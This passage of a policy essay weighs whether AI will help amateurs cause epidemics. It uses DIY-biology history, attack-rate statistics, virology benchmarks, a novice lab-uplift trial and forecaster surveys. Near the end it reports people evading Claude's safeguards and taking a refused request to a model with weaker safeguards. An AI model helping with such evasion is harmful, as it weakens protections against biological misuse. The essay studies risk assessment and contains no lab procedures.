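In October 2026 scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, attacked the whole line of reasoning. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written with four colleagues, argue that the term lumps together skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They care less about why a skill is hard to put into words than about how long it takes to learn and whether a dangerous outcome depends on it. Their estimates run as follows:

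| Skill | Time to acquire |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques such as pipetting | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues agree that expert judgement is a real barrier to novices, but argue that the simplest route to causing biological harm needs only foundational skills, which ordinary people can learn. They say training material is plentiful, novices become competent within weeks, and many procedures tolerate a fair amount of error. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022. Some 7,500 students enter iGEM each year, and teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. The paper concludes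 that a few months of practice can remove the inexperience that a security policy might rely on.

The timetable is plausible and fits the experience of the Manchester hobbyists, who took weeks to learn pipetting. The figures for degrees and students are less helpful, because most of these people learned with teachers beside them. The figures do show that a great many people already have basic laboratory skills, but that is a reason to worry about trained people, and the original fear was about amateurs.

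The argument depends mostly on the claim about the simplest route, which is hard for outsiders to check because publishing the full evidence would come close to publishing instructions. They have to take the claim partly on trust, as they do the opposite claim that a beginner would fail at the remaining steps.

Another argument is that the barriers to DIY biology are weakening. Community laboratories run practical workshops and let novices work alongside professionals, so a determined beginner can learn skills outside formal education. Equipment has become easier to obtain, and controls on the supply of biological materials have gaps. There is a precedent in computing, where early security depended on a small number of trained operators, an approach that stopped working once millions of untrained people had their own machines.

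This objection is fair against anyone who assumes that the amateurs of 2012 show what amateurs will always be able to do. Still, the organisers whom Eireiner interviewed had little capacity to train people, and a beginner in a community laboratory learns in front of other members. Falling barriers matter most when someone can learn quickly and alone, and the workshops are not evidence that people can.

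Some of these disagreements are about facts. Nobody in the dispute has good figures for how long untrained people need when they work alone, or how often they fail at routine procedures. A trial with harmless materials could provide those figures. Further testing may also show what was in the Las Vegas garage.

The larger disagreement is about what an attack would require. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes weapons that a state could depend on, whereas Jia and colleagues consider the least demanding way to do harm, so her history and their timetable could both be right. Jefferson and colleagues already accept the danger of an attack that makes some people ill. Someone still has to show that routine skills would be enough to cause the epidemic Rees feared, or explain which of the harder skills an attacker could do without. A small attack could also become a large one if the disease were contagious.

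### Twenty quiet years

People who doubt the threat often point out that no DIY biologist is known to have carried out a biological attack in about 20 years. It is worth working out how much this proves. Suppose that the risk of an attack is the same every year, and call it *p*. Suppose also that what happens in one year has no effect on the next. The chance of getting through one year without an attack is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through 20 is that number multiplied by itself 20 times. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which so long a quiet spell would have only a 5% chance of happening:

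(1 − *p*)^20 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

Twenty years without an attack are therefore compatible with a yearly risk of almost 14%, or an attack about every seven years on average. This is an upper bound, not an estimate. The true figure could be far lower, but the lack of attacks alone can't establish that. A 20-year gap would happen about 36% of the time if the yearly risk were 5%, and about 82% of the time if it were 1%, so the record favours the lower figure by only a little more than two to one. It would take about 300 years without an attack to bring the upper bound down to 1%.

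Counting each laboratory separately doesn't solve the problem. If 100 laboratories have each gone 20 years without producing an attacker, the upper bound for any one of them falls to about 0.15% a year, but the upper bound for all 100 together is still 14%.

Worried forecasters reject the assumption that the risk is constant. If more people acquire dangerous skills every year, the early years, when hardly anyone had them, are poor evidence of the risk in later years.

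A much lower figure would need evidence about the steps before an attack: how many people have tried, how far they got and what stopped them. Aum's failures and the Soviet virologists' five years of training are evidence of this kind, and they justify a figure well below 14% for a large attack by an amateur. They are weaker evidence about a small attack, and they come from a time when a beginner who got stuck had to find a human expert.

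## Does the comparison with AI hold?

The history of DIY biology supplies an argument for discounting forecasts that AI will help amateurs cause epidemics. It has four steps:

1. In the 2000s experts saw that amateurs were getting access to the tools of biology, and inferred that many would soon be able to cause an epidemic with them.
2. The attacks that the experts feared did not follow.
3. Forecasters now make the same inference from access to ability, with chatbots in place of cheap equipment and published instructions.
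4. Their forecasts therefore deserve less confidence than they would otherwise get.

The second step adds little support, since 20 years without an attack are compatible with a yearly risk of almost 14%. The trouble hobbyists had with basic techniques is better evidence. The argument depends mostly on the third step. People who expect epidemics because anyone can now ask a chatbot for laboratory instructions are repeating the old inference, but measurements of what beginners can do with AI don't rely on that inference, so an earlier generation's bad guess is no reason to doubt them.

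The argument from DIY biology has no obvious author. Steph Batalis of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology comes close to making it in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, where she observes that people with the skills to use a biological weapon don't necessarily want to. According to the article, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet attacks remain extremely rare. But this concerns the motives of trained people, while the argument from DIY biology is about what untrained people are able to do.

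### Sundaram on AI

Sundaram has studied both subjects, but her essay on AI and biological weapons for Cambridge's engineering biology website (undated, but later than March 2025) doesn't mention DIY biology. Some of her reasoning still supports the comparison. She warns against a "tendency to imbue AI with near-magical qualities" and wants forecasters to specify which kind of AI they mean. Chatbots and specialised tools for designing proteins have different strengths. Assessments of chatbots alone have ranged from serious alarm to finding them about as useful as an ordinary internet search.

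She thinks AI is most likely to help with design. A weapon would still need repeated testing in the real world, and she calls the move to physical work "a significant pinch point". Instructions from a chatbot are therefore unlikely to be enough.

She draws here on a March 2025 report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. It concluded that AI tools could already help to design biomolecules, including toxins, but could not modify pathogens to make them more harmful or design new viruses. The conclusion about new viruses is already dated. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange describes a later experiment in which AI designed new viruses that infect bacteria, and some of them worked in the laboratory. Specialists ran that experiment, so it does not show what amateurs could do. It is also consistent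 with the Academies' other conclusion, that better design tools do not necessarily make the physical work easier.

Sundaram accepts that the physical barrier may not last. Biologists are trying to automate and standardise their work for good reasons, and she asks whether this, together with more interactive AI training, might reduce the need for tacit knowledge.

She also asks who would want to cause this kind of harm, and why, even if all the tools were available. She suggests that AI might affect the answer by spreading narratives that make biological weapons seem useful or necessary. If so, AI could make more people willing to cause harm as well as able to, whereas cheap laboratory equipment was never likely to make more people willing.

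### The forecasts

The warning most like Rees's comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In a passage that Transformer quotes, he writes that renting a powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". He worries that there may be many such people, and that one of them will eventually act if they have an easy way to kill millions. Few people would dispute that giving a large population such a method would be dangerous, so the disagreement is about whether AI provides one.

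In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts put the risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched expert virologists at troubleshooting. Moulange puts the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1% to 2%.

These forecasts are better than "soon" because they include a period and a condition that someone can check. But the forecast of a fivefold rise still depends on an inference from what AI can answer to what people can do with the answers.

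### Tests on a screen

By one measure, AI met the survey's condition in early 2025. The questions in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test are about what has gone wrong in an experiment, and they often include a photograph. According to Moulange, expert virologists scored about 22% on questions in their own specialities, teams of experts about 40%, and the best AI about 45%. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the experts.

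The test seriously weakened the idea that troubleshooting skill can't be put into words. Jasper Götting of SecureBio suggested to Transformer that people may call such knowledge "tacit" only because nobody can keep so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience to connect them. That would make much of it weak tacit knowledge, the kind someone could write down. But the test can't measure physical skill, and experts wrote the questions, whereas a beginner may not know which details of a failed experiment are worth reporting.

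Beginners do gain a lot from AI when the whole task is on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study of eight sets of such tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. It also cites work finding that current models can accurately guide a user through producing a live virus. Accurate guidance does not prove that a beginner could follow it, which is why laboratory trials are important.

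### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial, which took place in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a nonprofit in Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with no human teacher, to work on five tasks that stood in for parts of the process of making a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

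Four people with AI finished the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut a beginner's chance of success by about three quarters or raised it from 6.6% to about 17%. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The "no significant difference" result therefore means that the trial found no large effect but could easily have missed a moderate one.

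In the partial results, people with AI were ahead of those without it at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit.

One result counts against relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but 55% of the internet-only group and 69% of the AI group managed it. This fits the view of Jia and colleagues that foundational skills take weeks to learn. But the trial was easier in some ways than working at home would be for an amateur, because the organisers provided the laboratory and materials and let people do the tasks separately.

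### What the forecasters expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the median predictions with what happened:

| Group | Success with internet only | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) | 8% | 16% |
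| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This is about as close as anyone has come to testing the inference behind the early warnings. The experts overestimated beginners, as the argument from DIY biology would predict, and the virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated them the most. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's weapons scientists had made the same mistake when they first called the work easy. With only 17 virologists, the difference between the groups is uncertain, but most respondents in every group guessed too high.

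The survey also gives a rough idea of how much a mistake like this should change a forecast. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After seeing the trial's results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, so the group became less confident in the forecast, as the fourth step recommends, but was far from dismissing it. The original estimates varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 0.005% to 1%.

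According to forecasts respondents gave in advance, the median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

### Newer models

The trial's models were about a year and a half old by December 2026. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, according to an essay from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI. In the essay, one of the trial's senior authors calls it a "snapshot" of mid-2025 and proposes running new trials about twice a year. Such trials may also understate what AI can do for people in the real world, according to the essay, because those people have more time to learn how to use it.

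A reanalysis suggests that the age of the models matters a good deal. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reexamined the participants' chats and notebooks. One core task begins with choosing materials, which people can do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group who chose correctly, but according to the notebooks, only 29 used a workable approach in their final attempt. The others had often received bad advice from the AI. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

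Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to choose correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been the most capable at the bench. It also covers only one of the three core tasks. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that the 2025 result applies to current AI.

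There is little direct evidence about late-2026 models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan using either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. The company concluded that neither model gave novices material help. But the result was not statistically significant, the novices did no laboratory work, and comparing two models reveals little about how either compares with the internet alone. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

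### A teacher that answers questions

The largest difference between AI and the tools of the 2000s is that AI can respond. A kit comes with the same instructions for everyone, and they don't help with problems the manufacturer did not foresee. A chatbot user can send a photograph of the failed experiment, ask what happened and try again. AI that taught well enough would also give amateurs some of the ability, whereas the third step of the argument treats it as one more thing they have access to.

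In the Active Site trial, this advantage was smaller than it sounds. Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image. On the cell-growing task, the people who used AI most did no better than the rest. Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while participants without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

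Much of the problem was that beginners could not tell good advice from bad. A beginner may spend days acting on a wrong answer that an expert might have noticed and discarded. For the same reason, beginners could gain more than experts when models make fewer mistakes. The trial is therefore weak evidence against the claim that a future model whose answers are nearly always right would help beginners, although even that model could not do the manual work for them.

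People can also learn from AI in private. Members of a community laboratory may notice an odd experiment, but only the company that runs a chatbot could notice odd questions, and if the model runs on the user's own computer, there may be no one who could.

### People with some training

Moulange, who works at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thinks the debate has focused on the wrong people. He expects AI to make the most difference to people with intermediate skills, because complete novices will mostly fail even with help, and the most capable state programmes can already do terrible things without it. He compares this with programming, where AI helps software engineers more than people who have never written code. He suspects researchers study novices partly because undergraduates are plentiful and cheap to recruit.

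Company trials give Moulange some support. He reports that when Anthropic tested people with doctorates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, gave them almost no advantage. Claude Opus 4 helped quite a bit, and by the end of the year Opus 4.5 helped enough to bring the result close to the company's danger threshold. The samples were small, and the tests concerned planning on paper. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with trained biologists, which is a serious gap if he is right about where the danger lies.

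His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, put the idea as an S-shaped curve, with skill along the bottom and the chance of success up the side. A simple version is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

where *s* is a person's skill at some task and *p* is the chance of succeeding. Suppose AI adds 1 to everyone's skill. With invented starting points, the results are:

| Person | Without AI | With AI | Gain in percentage points |
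|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner (*s* = −5) | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.1 |
| Partly trained (*s* = −0.5) | 38% | 62% | 24 |
| Expert (*s* = 4) | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 |

The partly trained person's chances rise by far the most in absolute terms, as Moulange says. But the beginner's chances grow by a larger factor, and there are many more beginners. In this example, if more than about 22 beginners tried for every partly trained person, beginners would account for most of the extra successes. Moulange identifies the person whom AI helps most, but working out which group adds most to the risk also requires knowing how many people in each would try, and nobody has good figures for that.

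If Moulange is right, the history of hobbyists is a poor guide to the main danger from AI. Some of the amateurs of 2012 could not master pipetting, but it would not delay a disaffected biology graduate, and a community laboratory's failures reveal little about what that graduate could do with expert advice always available. Moulange also thinks AI could have helped past terrorist groups with some of their mistakes, so their failures may now be less reassuring.

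### Who was involved in Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes people caught using Claude for biological research that could have supported weapons development. It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic called the people in the five biological cases "working scientists", according to McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. None was a hobbyist. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, says that one case involved a group tied to a military research institute, a second involved a scientist with state funding, and a third involved a scientist in a country where Anthropic blocks access to Claude.

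The cases do not establish that anyone was making a weapon. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could determine from them whether or how the research was connected to a state weapons programme. Military institutes also study diseases to protect their own troops, and scientists may hide their location simply because they want the best tools. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the cases were "evidence not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". The company took them as evidence that researchers linked to "state actors of concern" routinely evade its controls.

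The cases fit Moulange's view better than Amodei's, but they are an unrepresentative sample. Anthropic published its most notable cases rather than typical ones, and a professional's long, technical project may be easier to notice than a beginner's scattered questions. An amateur who gave up after one refusal would be unlikely to appear in a case study. A refusal also doesn't always end the attempt. Gounder reports that when Claude declined to help the group with military ties, the group sent its request to another company's model with weaker safeguards.
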